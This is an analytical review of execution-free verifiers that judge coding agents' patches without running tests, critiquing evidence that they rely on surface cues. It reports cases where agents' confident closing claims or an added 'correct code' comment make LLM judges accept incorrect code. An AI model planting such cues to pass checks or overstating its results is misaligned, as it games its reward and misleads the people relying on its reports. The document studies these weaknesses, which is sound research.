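# Execution-free verifiers for coding agents and their reliance on surface features instead of correctness

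## What is an execution-free verifier, and what is it used for?

An execution-free verifier is a model that estimates whether a change to a program is correct by reading the change, without running the program. Researchers build these verifiers mainly for coding agents, which are language models that use a terminal and a file editor to work on a software problem over many steps. If a developer runs an agent sixteen times on the same bug, some runs may fix it while others don't, and an execution-free verifier can choose which result to submit. These verifiers can also select good runs as training examples for new agents, and supply the reward when an agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

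A model that only reads code may respond to features that have little to do with whether the code works. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that execution-free verifiers are biased and often rely on "stylistic features".

### From one issue to one patch

Most reported scores in this field come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems. Each problem starts from a GitHub issue that the maintainers of a Python project have already resolved, so a known good fix exists. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with software engineers, who reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

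OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one of the smaller problems, from the web framework Django. Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username with a trailing newline gets through. The pattern appears in two classes, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode, and Django's developers fixed both by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

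An agent that receives this issue might search the repository, open the file with the patterns, write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the file and stop. The trajectory is the full record of that run: the agent's thoughts, its actions, and whatever the terminal or editor returned. The patch is the set of code changes the agent submits. A trajectory is usually far longer than its patch. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected successful trajectories that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

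Suppose that four runs on the Django issue end in four patches, invented here for illustration:

- Patch A replaces `$` with `\Z` in both classes.
- Patch B makes the same replacement, but only in the ASCII class.
- Patch C keeps `$` and puts `(?!\n)` in front of it in both classes, which also blocks the newline.
- Patch D strips whitespace from a copy of the username before checking it, so the bad username still passes.

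The benchmark uses hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the verifier sees, to decide which of these patches are correct. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others passed before and must still pass, so that a fix doesn't break something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. Tests that cover both classes would accept A and C and reject B and D. Outside a benchmark, nobody has hidden tests for a new issue, so a verifier has to choose the patch.

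Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K patches is correct, and Best@K is the share for which the verifier picks a correct patch. With ten problems and four patches for each, Pass@4 is 70% if seven problems have at least one correct patch, and Best@4 is 50% if the verifier picks a correct patch for five. If 16 of the 40 patches are correct, choosing at random would succeed 40% of the time. The verifier has then improved on random choice by 10 percentage points out of a possible 30.

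The gap is large in practice too. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, measured it for a language model prompted to judge patches, while the two earlier studies trained their own verifiers. All three used SWE-bench Verified:

| Study | Patches per issue (K) | Without a verifier | Best@K | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
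| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 16 | 39.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% |

The column "without a verifier" gives the success rate of a single attempt or, in the last row, of a random pick. By these figures, the verifiers gave between 28% and 51% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. The agents differ between rows, so the verifiers can't be ranked from this table.

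### Why avoid running the code?

The alternative, an execution-based verifier, runs tests and scores a patch by the ones it passes. It can use the project's existing tests or new ones that a model writes, though model-written tests have faults of their own. For the Django issue, a test of a few lines would separate A and C from B and D more reliably than reading them would.

The main difficulty is getting tests to run at all. A test needs the right versions of Python and every library the project depends on, and often some project-specific setup. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core hours preparing 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, and the system images take up 6 terabytes. They also released 64,689 tasks from 358 repositories without working environments.

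*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that many private, corporate and older codebases lack a reproducible environment or an adequate test suite. Agents can still work on such codebases. Zeng and colleagues ran four frontier models in a plain Linux image without the projects' dependencies, and the average solve rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points. Agents can therefore produce many patches for a repository even when there is no way to test them.

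The case for avoiding execution is weaker when an environment already exists. Zeng and colleagues timed 7,680 agent runs during reinforcement learning and compared three sources of reward, including running the tests. An agent's run took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring the result added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the source. Execution-free scoring with a model also consumes tokens, and *LatentSift* (2026) is designed to reduce the number needed. The time and tokens add up in training, where one training run evaluates patches on the order of 100,000 times, according to *Agentic Interpretation* (2026).

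A test suite also returns only pass or fail, so it cannot rank two patches that both pass or both fail. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that this makes test results a sparse reward for reinforcement learning, and that a continuous score can separate patches that get the same test result. This helps only if differences in the score reflect real differences between the patches.

### The main kinds

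Many execution-free verifiers are language models trained to score trajectories. Researchers collect trajectories, run tests once to label each as successful or unsuccessful, and fine-tune a model (train it further) to predict the label. After training, the model scores new trajectories without running tests.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that has not been trained as a verifier. It receives the issue and the patch and estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. The judge in the table above was GPT-5, which received only the issue and the final patch.

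Similarity methods compare patches with each other. In the version that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, a standard text-matching routine measures how much each patch overlaps with the other candidates, and the patch with the highest average overlap is selected. This is a verifier only in a loose sense, because it doesn't use a model. The method relies on the assumption that independent runs agree more often when they are right, and it fails when most runs make the same mistake. A variant has a strong agent write its own fix and then has a model rate how closely each candidate resembles that fix. This variant could underrate Patch C, which solves the problem in a different way.

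With patches from the agent Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the text-matching routine raised the success rate from 39.6% for a random pick to 47.6%, compared with 50.2% for the GPT-5 judge. The routine therefore achieved about three quarters of the judge's gain, even though it has no representation of what code does. The proportion was nearly the same for the weaker agent Qwen3-32B.

Rubric grading scores a patch against a checklist. A model writes criteria for the issue and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric for the Django issue might require that both classes reject trailing newlines (weight 3), that other usernames are unaffected (weight 2), and that the edit stays in one file (weight 1). Patch B fails only the first criterion, so it scores 3/6, or 0.5. Patch A scores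 1.0. The result depends on whether the rubric covers both classes.

### The YES/NO score

Pan and colleagues introduced the trained scorer that many later ones copy. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the issue and the agent's trajectory, and fine-tuned it to answer YES for a success and NO for a failure. A language model doesn't simply emit one answer. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the verifier's score comes from the probabilities of those two:

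score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20 for patch A, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For patch B, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.08, so the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The verifier submits B, which fails the hidden tests. The score doesn't show why the model rated B higher. The model may have missed the second class, or the agent's confident summary at the end of run B may have raised the probability of YES.

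The training set was small, with 1,318 successful trajectories and an equal number of failures. Of the successful trajectories, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from Pan and colleagues' own agent. A verifier trained on both sources reached a Best@8 of about 27%, while one trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off around 22%. Each trajectory has a single label, so the training data doesn't identify which part of it made the run a success.

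Jain and colleagues kept the YES/NO format and added the final patch as a separate input. Shum and colleagues also kept the format, but trained on roughly 100,000 trajectories and extended the maximum input from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. The longer input matters with newer agents, because in Shum and colleagues' tests a 32,000-token window held only 12.5% of the trajectories, while a 128,000-token window held 99.5%.

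### Ranking and calibration

Best@K evaluates only the patch that the verifier ranks highest for each issue. A verifier that filters training data or supplies rewards has to score every patch sensibly, and two other measures assess this.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patch at 0.9 scores above all three incorrect patches and the patch at 0.4 scores above two, so the correct patch scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning scores at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

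Calibration error measures how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the share of patches that are correct. Shum and colleagues sort the scores into ten bins, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct patches, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of patches in each bin. For example, if 60 of 100 patches score 0.9 and 36 of those 60 are correct, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the other 40 score 0.2 and 8 of them are correct, the gap is zero. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Halving every score would change the calibration error but not AUC or Best@K.

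A verifier can have a fairly high AUC and still be of little use for choosing patches. Shum and colleagues applied the SWE-Gym verifier to 32 runs per issue from a newer agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, and measured an AUC of 0.752. Yet the patches it picked were correct on 65.4% of issues, while a single attempt by the same agent succeeded on 67.0%. The verifier's short input window may be part of the reason, and the way people compute AUC is probably another. Shum and colleagues pool all 16,000 trajectories, so in nearly every pair of a correct and an incorrect patch, the two patches are for different issues. A verifier can order many of those pairs correctly just by detecting which issues are easy, which doesn't help it choose among patches for the same issue.

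AUC also depends on the test data. Zeng and colleagues measured only 0.61 for the same SWE-Gym verifier on their own sample from SWE-bench Verified. The best of the four earlier trained scorers in their comparison reached 0.667 there, and four general-purpose models prompted to act as judges scored between 0.694 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.759 (GPT-5.4). On a second sample, from a multilingual benchmark, GPT-5.4 dropped to 0.595 and no longer led the trained scorers.

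### Surface cues

A surface cue is any feature that can change without changing the patch's behaviour. Some surface cues are stylistic, such as variable names, comments, layout and the tone of the agent's commentary. Others are claims the agent makes about its work, such as that it reproduced the bug, that it handled the edge cases or that all tests pass. These claims count as surface cues because deleting them doesn't change the patch.

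Style should be distinguished from claims because a claim can be evidence. Giving weight to an agent's report of a test result is reasonable if the agent ran the test and reports it honestly, but misleads the verifier if the agent is wrong or exaggerates. A tidy comment is much weaker evidence of whether the code is correct. The R2E-Gym abstract refers to stylistic features, but the experiments behind it mostly concern the agent's thoughts, where tone and claims occur together. The trajectory also contains real terminal output, so an execution-free verifier may well read the results of code that the agent ran, even though it runs nothing itself.

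Zeng and colleagues use a different definition, in which "surface-level information" is anything a verifier can access without inspecting the repository. That would include the full logic of the patch. They describe a patch for the plotting library matplotlib that passed its tests, but the DeepSWE Verifier, a trained scorer, gave it only 0.035. The score is clearly an error, but its cause is unknown. The patch put the fix in an inline conditional, while the developers had introduced a helper variable. According to Shum and colleagues' comparison of verifier designs, the DeepSWE Verifier's input is the trajectory and the patch, without the developers' fix, so the low score cannot have come from comparing the two fixes.

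### What "correct" means

All of these measures use the hidden tests as ground truth, but some of the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

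The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one particular implementation. In one case the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a valid fix without a function of that name fails with an import error. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the issue didn't describe. One of those came from a change that fixed three separate bugs, but the problem description covered only one. OpenAI classed the faults in the remaining 5.1% as miscellaneous.

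The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not review 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems in this audit. Some of a verifier's apparent mistakes are therefore correct judgments compared against a wrong label. Wrong labels can also enter the training data, since trained scorers learn from test results. Shum and colleagues tried to limit this by dropping every problem that no run had solved.

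Tests can also be too lenient, and an audit of frequently failed problems is unlikely to reveal this. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored badly on a rubric. They found that 54% of the rubric's objections were substantive, most often that the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. GPT-5 classified the objections, so the figure is only suggestive.

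Prompted judges may also have been trained on the answers. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the Django username fix, including the change to `\Z`, from the problem's identifier alone. A judge that had memorised the fix could approve patch A because it matches the official solution. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it has since audited in a similar way.

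## How was the reliance on surface features first diagnosed?

Jain and colleagues first diagnosed the reliance on surface features through two experiments in their R2E-Gym study, released in April 2025. In the first, they removed parts of a verifier's input and measured how much worse it became at choosing patches. In the second, they took an incorrect patch that the verifier had approved and looked for the passages of the trajectory that received the most weight in that decision. The experiments take up about a page of the study, which is mostly about training environments for coding agents. The diagnosis mainly serves as an argument for a hybrid verifier, which combines the execution-free score with test results.

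Neither experiment changed the variable names, comments or layout of a patch, so the evidence does not fully support the phrase "stylistic features" in the abstract.

### The verifier and its task

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model, to answer YES or NO to whether a trajectory was successful. The training set contained 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. Some came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from a 32-billion-parameter agent they had trained. They included their own agent's runs because a similar mixture had worked best for Pan and colleagues. The training problems came from repositories that don't appear in SWE-bench.

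They then ran their agent 26 times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 13,000 runs. One run per problem used a temperature of 0, at which the model always takes the most probable next token. The other 25 used temperatures of 0.8 and 0.9, which make token choice more random, so that the runs would differ.

On 322 of the problems, at least one of the 26 patches was correct. The verifier picked a correct patch on 214 of these, 42 more than a single attempt solves, and an incorrect patch on the other 108. If the verifier is biased towards surface cues, the bias should help to explain those 108 failures.

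### Leaving out parts of the input

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed. Jain and colleagues trained separate verifiers on different parts of the input and compared them on the same task. The last column converts Best@26 into problems:

| Input to the verifier | Accuracy | Best@26 | Correct picks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% | 214 |
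| Patch and trajectory without agent thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% | 207 |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% | 188 |

The middle row of the published table is labeled "Traj. - Thoughts", meaning the trajectory without the agent's thoughts. Some text versions of the paper drop the dash, leaving "Traj Thoughts", which looks like a verifier that received only the thoughts. If such a verifier had reached 41.4%, the thoughts alone would contain nearly all the information that the full verifier used, which would strongly support the diagnosis.

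The dash is a minus sign. In an earlier draft of the table, still in the paper's source file, Jain and colleagues labelled the same figures "[Final Patch + Traj. - Thoughts]". This verifier received the patch, the agent's actions and the outputs the agent saw, but none of the agent's commentary.

Removing the whole trajectory lowered Best@26 by 5.2 percentage points, or 26 problems. Removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.4 points, or 7 problems. The other 19 problems were lost only when the actions and outputs were also removed. These results only partly support the conclusion of Jain and colleagues that verifiers "heavily rely on trajectory features, such as agent thoughts". The table supports the reliance on trajectory features, but the thoughts look like a minor part of the trajectory's value.

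Accuracy, presumably the share of YES and NO answers that agree with the hidden tests, fell by 3.05 points without the thoughts and by 3.81 points without any of the trajectory. The thoughts therefore account for 80% of the loss in accuracy, but only 27% of the loss in Best@26.

The difference may arise because thoughts show how hard a problem was for the agent, since an agent that struggles will often write that it is struggling. As with AUC, recognising easy problems would raise the accuracy without helping much in the choice between patches for the same problem. Alternatively, the verifier without thoughts may rank patches almost as well but score them too high or too low overall, so that more scores fall on the wrong side of the line between YES and NO. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

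It is also unclear which trajectories the accuracy figures come from. If they come from the 13,000 test runs, about 66% of the answers should be NO, so the patch-only verifier's 68.01% would be barely better than always answering NO. On a balanced set, always answering NO would score 50%, and 68.01% would be a respectable result.

### Could the gaps be chance?

With only 500 problems, some of the differences in Best@26 may be due to chance. The standard error of a single score near 43% is about 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Comparing two verifiers on the same problems can be more precise, because only problems where one succeeds and the other fails contribute to the gap. With D such problems, the standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of D, measured in problems.

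Suppose D is 100 for both comparisons, so the standard error is 10 problems. The 26-problem gap is 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual if the two verifiers were equally good. The 7-problem gap is only 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues don't report D, but the loss from removing the whole trajectory is probably real, because the gap of 26 stays above two standard errors unless D is 169 or more, which would be quite extreme. The loss from removing the thoughts could easily be zero, because the gap of 7 reaches two standard errors only if D is 12 or less, which would require the two verifiers to have the same result on at least 488 of the 500 problems.

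This calculation covers only the variation from the choice of problems. Training adds more, because each row in the table is a separately trained verifier, and retraining on the same data could produce somewhat different picks. Jain and colleagues give a margin of 1.2 points for their agent's 34.4% success rate but none for the ablation, and they don't mention repeated training runs. According to the project's code repository, they have released the verifier's training trajectories, so other researchers could train each version several times.

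The draft table in the source file also contains results that didn't make it into the published version. They deserve less weight for that reason, but they are useful as a check on how stable the numbers are:

| What the draft removes from the input | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Actions | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Thoughts and actions | 69.6% | 42.2% |
| Outputs the agent saw | 70.2% | 43.2% |

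The verifier with both the thoughts and the actions removed from its input did slightly better than the one with only the thoughts removed. Taking away more information shouldn't improve a verifier, so differences of about one point in this table probably mean very little. Two of the draft verifiers also beat the one with the full input by 0.4 points (2 problems).

None of these partial removals lowered the score by more than 1.4 points, but removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2. This is probably because the parts of a trajectory repeat much of the same information. An agent that runs a script and sees it pass will usually write that the script passed, so the verifier can still read the result if only the output or only the agent's report is removed.

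This overlap also makes it hard to say how much of the loss comes from removing the thoughts. In the published table, the thoughts are removed first, which accounts for 7 of the 26 problems lost. In the draft figures, the outputs can be removed first instead. That loses no problems, so the whole loss is then attributed to the thoughts and actions together. The ablation can show that the trajectory as a whole is useful, but not how much each part contributes.

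### Is a useful trajectory a sign of bias?

Jain and colleagues argue that the patch alone determines whether a solution is correct, so a verifier that does better with the trajectory must be biased, relying on something other than correctness. The premise holds for the hidden tests, since deleting the trajectory would not change any test result. However, the tests run the patch inside the full repository, which a patch-only verifier doesn't have.

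In the Django example, Patch B fixes only one of the two classes. A patch usually contains the changed lines and a few lines around them, so a verifier given only Patch B may have no evidence that a second class exists. The trajectory probably includes the agent opening the file, where both classes would be visible. A verifier that rejects Patch B because the trajectory shows a second, unfixed class has used the trajectory to judge the code.

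The terminal output in a trajectory is also useful evidence. The R2E-Gym agent has instructions to reproduce the bug with a script, find the cause, fix it and test the fix. If the script still fails after the last edit, that is a good reason for the verifier to answer NO.

Adding trajectories raised the number of correct picks by 26, so they must contain some useful signal. But 26 is a net figure, and the trajectories could still have misled the verifier on many problems. For example, they might have led it to the correct patch on 60 problems and away from it on 34. Finding the harmful cases would require comparing the two verifiers problem by problem and reading the trajectories where the patch-only verifier did better.

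Retraining creates another difficulty, which favours the diagnosis. A verifier trained without thoughts will learn to use whatever else is available. Its small drop in performance shows that the thoughts are replaceable, but the full verifier may still depend on them heavily. Measuring that dependence would require keeping the full verifier fixed and changing its input, for example by deleting or rewriting the thoughts in a trajectory, to see how far the score moves.

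The ablation also can't support Jain and colleagues' suggestion that the verifier relies on thoughts "over the final patch", because all three verifiers received the patch. No row in the table removes the patch, although on the project page they describe the table as showing that "removing patches or thoughts reduces performance". A row without the patch would be hard to interpret anyway, because the agent's edits also appear in the trajectory.

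### The attention analysis

The second experiment looks inside the verifier. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it computes, for every token, a set of weights over the earlier tokens. These weights, called attention scores, control how much information flows from each earlier token to the current one. Jain and colleagues used them to search for the parts of a trajectory that mattered most for the verdict:

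1. They gave the verifier a trajectory and let it predict its answer, which in their example was YES.
2. They took the attention scores between that answer and the tokens of the trajectory.
3. They moved a window along the trajectory and averaged the scores of the tokens inside it.
4. They displayed the windows with the highest averages.

A model has several sets of attention scores in each of its many layers, and the description omits how Jain and colleagues combined them. It also omits the window length and the windows' scores, so readers can see which windows ranked highest but not by how much.

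The example is a run on sympy-24443, a problem from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The agent concluded that the original code failed because it called `.inverse()` on permutations, which don't have that method, so the agent used `**-1` to compute the inverse instead. The patch was incorrect, but the verifier predicted YES.

The main text shows the two windows with the highest attention. One is the agent's closing summary, a numbered list in which the agent says it reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, handled edge cases and kept the code backward compatible. The other begins with "Great! The fix works" and then explains the change. On the project page, Jain and colleagues point to the confident words in these passages, such as "Successfully", "Great" and "works".

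The appendix adds two more windows from the same run. In one, the agent approves its own changes, lists several improvements and reruns its reproduction script. The other shows that the script finished without an error and printed "SUCCESS" for two mathematical groups.

That last window complicates the diagnosis because it is compatible with two different mistakes. The output came from running the patched code, and it agrees with the agent's claim that the fix works. But it was weak evidence, because the agent had written the script itself and the script evidently missed whatever made the patch incorrect. A verifier could have approved the patch because the script succeeded, in which case it would need better tests, or because the agent sounded pleased, in which case it would need to ignore tone.

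The windows about the fix are similarly mixed. The passage that starts with "Great!" also gives a technical explanation of the bug and the solution, so high average attention across the passage can't show whether the verifier responded to the enthusiasm or to the explanation.

Another, more general problem with using attention as an explanation is that attention scores measure how much the model reads from a position, but not how the information there affected the answer. By the later layers, a token's representation can include information from earlier text, so a model that attends heavily to the closing summary could be getting information about the code before it. A direct test would replace "Great! The fix works" with a neutral sentence and recompute the verifier's score. If the score hardly changed, the wording had little influence, however much attention it received. Jain and colleagues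 don't report such a test.

They also don't report what the verifier attended to in other runs. Perhaps it attends to the closing summary in every trajectory, including the ones it judges correctly and the ones it rejects, because the summary condenses a long record into a few lines. In that case the attention pattern would not explain why the verifier failed on this run. To support the statement that verifiers "disproportionately attend to agent thoughts", they would need to compare this run with others and measure how much of a typical trajectory consists of thoughts. The published evidence is one run out of 13,000, chosen because the verifier got it wrong.

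### From "heuristics" to "stylistic features"

Jain and colleagues vary the wording of their claim. They present the experiments under the cautious heading "Execution-Free Verifiers can rely on heuristics", and their main example of a heuristic is the agent's thoughts. Later in the same discussion, they write that the verifier "can use" the sentiment in those thoughts as a substitute for judging the patch. On the project page, they write of "over-reliance on non-patch related signals". In the abstract, they write that execution-free verifiers "are biased and often rely on stylistic features".

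"Non-patch related signals" describes most closely what the ablation tested. The phrase covers everything in the trajectory, including file contents and test results, which are not matters of style. "Stylistic features" normally suggests things like naming, formatting and comments, which the experiments provide no information about. The word "often" also has little support, because the study doesn't count how many of the verifier's errors have this cause.

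Jain and colleagues kept the stronger wording in the abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In the background to their own study, Raghavendra and colleagues similarly describe execution-free verification as "sometimes sensitive to surface-level cues", such as stylistic patterns and "non-semantic artifacts". "Sometimes" is more careful than "often", but a reader could still think that someone had already measured the effect of style on these verifiers, which the R2E-Gym experiments did not do.

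The results support the narrower conclusion that, for one 14-billion-parameter verifier and one agent, access to the trajectory probably improved the choice of patches. The verifier's decisions therefore depended on more than the patch. The SymPy run also shows that the verifier could approve an incorrect patch when the trajectory was full of claims of success. Such claims may have misled it there and in other runs, and the study gave researchers a good reason to investigate this.

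One could start with the 108 problems on which the verifier missed an available correct patch. For each, one could compare the trajectory the verifier chose with a correct one it passed over, and record which agent made more confident claims and which had better test results. If the chosen agents were usually more confident but had no better test results, the case for a bias towards a confident tone would be much stronger. Rewriting only the confident passages and rescoring the trajectories would then show whether the tone had caused the error.

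## Do surface changes alone alter a model's verdict on code?

Surface changes alone can alter a model's verdict on short programs. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to programs from a coding contest. All six models they tested then accepted more of the programs, including more of those that didn't work. There is much less evidence on repository patches. The most direct experiment so far is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, where Li (2026) showed judges an agent's closing message along with its patch and found no average rise in wrongly accepted patches.

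### Keeping the behaviour fixed

Researchers can measure the effect of a surface cue by giving a model the same code with and without it. Both versions behave identically, so hidden tests would give them the same result. If the verdict changes more often between the two versions than when the model judges the same input twice, the cue must be the reason for the difference.

The R2E-Gym ablation couldn't isolate a cue in this way, because it removed information along with tone and compared separately trained verifiers.

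A verifier's scores on ordinary patches don't settle whether it is judging appearance or correctness either, because the two tend to go together. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes an open-weight agent for software repair, patches that changed one to four lines resolved the issue 81.7% of the time, while patches of more than 100 lines did so only 41.7% of the time. A verifier that gives long patches low scores may be penalising length or finding faults that are more common in long patches. Much of the link between patch size and success seems to come from the issues themselves, since size was no longer a statistically significant predictor after adjustment for issue difficulty and other factors.

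A controlled test also needs incorrect code. If every program were correct, a cue that made a model accept everything would look like an improvement.

### Six changes to contest programs

Moon and colleagues took 200 problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) from a beginners' programming contest. For each problem, they randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution written by people, for a total of 2,000 programs. The incorrect programs ran but produced wrong answers. They deleted all existing comments and then made one kind of change at a time.

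The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each received the task description and one program, reasoned in writing, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

| Kind of change | What the researchers did | Usual effect on the judge | Average shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | Added the comment "correct code" | More lenient | 16.2 points |
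| Misleading task | Added two or three comments that misdescribe the code | Stricter | 15.3 points |
| Reverse authority | Added a comment that a beginner wrote the code | Stricter | 5.6 points |
| Variable renaming | Replaced each name with 24 random letters | More lenient | 4.3 points |
| Illusory complexity | Added a function that the program never calls | No clear direction | 3.1 points |
| Authority | Added a comment that an expert wrote the code | Slightly more lenient in some models | 1.7 points |

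The last column shows the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, across all judges, languages, and correct and incorrect programs. The figures for self-declared correctness and authority were calculated from the full published results.

The "correct code" comment had the most consistent effect, making judges more lenient in all 60 comparisons (six judges, five languages and two kinds of program). The authority comment may have had no effect, since a 1.7-point difference is only three or four programs out of 200.

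A misleading comment may not be purely a surface change, since a human reviewer might reasonably object to a comment that contradicts the code. But the judges were asked only whether the code did the task. In one published example, the judge copied the false description into its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program.

Moon and colleagues also report that larger models were no more robust. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 16.1. They shifted the larger Llama by 19.1 points and the smaller one by 11.7. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the smaller Llama accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs to begin with, so a comment that made it stricter could lower that figure by at most 12 points.

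### Names, length and imagined tests

In one of three follow-up experiments, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Python programs, Moon and colleagues varied the length of the random variable names from 1 to 48 letters. Compared with the original names, single letters made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. The researchers suggest that the judge may associate long names with sophistication.

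But random names also remove information. A name like `total_sum` indicates what a variable should hold, which can make a mistake easier to detect, and a judge that detects fewer mistakes will accept more programs. One published example fits this explanation. The judge's reasoning about the program became wrong after the renaming, whereas with the "correct code" comment the reasoning was sound but the verdict didn't follow from it.

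Renaming can still affect how well a more recent model understands code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs do. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76.4% when the researchers renamed the variables, and by about as much when they rewrote the code without changing its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro was more robust, and the average drop from renaming across all the models was much smaller. The models weren't asked to judge whether code was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether renaming would change their verdicts.

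In the second follow-up, Moon and colleagues added more unused functions. Eight of them made the programs five to six times as long. The judge then accepted 89.3% of the correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. This experiment can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity, because each added function increases both.

The third follow-up tested a possible remedy in which the model first wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and then reasoned through the program on those inputs without running it. Averaged over the six changes, the shift on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, but on correct programs it fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before. The procedure also lowered the model's mean accuracy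 on unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 66.8%.

### A lower bar for acceptance

On the Python programs, adding the "correct code" comment raised the share of incorrect programs that GPT-4o accepted from 36.9% to 49.0%. It also raised the share of correct programs accepted from 84.7% to 92.2%. Because this gain partly offset the added errors, mean accuracy across the two groups fell by only 2.3 points, from 73.9% to 71.6%.

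Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a stricter judge. Without the comment, it accepted 64.2% of the correct programs and 19.3% of the incorrect ones, and the comment raised these figures to 82.8% and 34.7%. Its mean accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.1% because acceptance increased slightly more for correct programs than for incorrect ones.

Both results look as if the comment lowered the bar for acceptance but left the judge about as able as before to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, can separate these two things. Suppose that a judge forms an internal score for each program and accepts every program above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is then:

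d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of incorrect programs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For GPT-4o, d′ is 1.024 − (−0.334), or about 1.36, without the comment and 1.44 with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, d′ rises from 1.23 to 1.34 with the comment. With 200 programs of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance, so they are no sign that the comment made either judge worse at telling the two kinds apart.

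### When only one candidate has the cue

If a surface cue makes a judge more lenient, that matters a great deal when the judge's approval alone decides whether to merge a patch. It matters less when the judge is choosing among candidates, if the cue affects all of them equally.

Suppose a verifier scores a correct patch 0.70 and an incorrect patch 0.60, and a confident comment raises a patch's score by 0.15. If both patches have the comment, the scores are 0.85 and 0.75, and the verifier still picks the correct patch. If only the incorrect patch has it, the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, and the verifier picks the incorrect patch.

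The Python results allow a similar calculation with real judges. Take one correct and one incorrect program, let the judge assess each separately, and pick the one it accepts. If it accepts both or neither, toss a coin. The chance of picking the correct program is:

½ + ½ × (share of correct programs accepted − share of incorrect programs accepted)

If neither program has the comment, or if both do, this is the same as the mean accuracy. The other two columns combine acceptance rates with and without the comment:

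| Judge | Neither has the comment | Both have it | Only the correct program has it | Only the incorrect program has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 71.6% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 74.1% | 81.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 70.7% | 83.4% | 53.6% |

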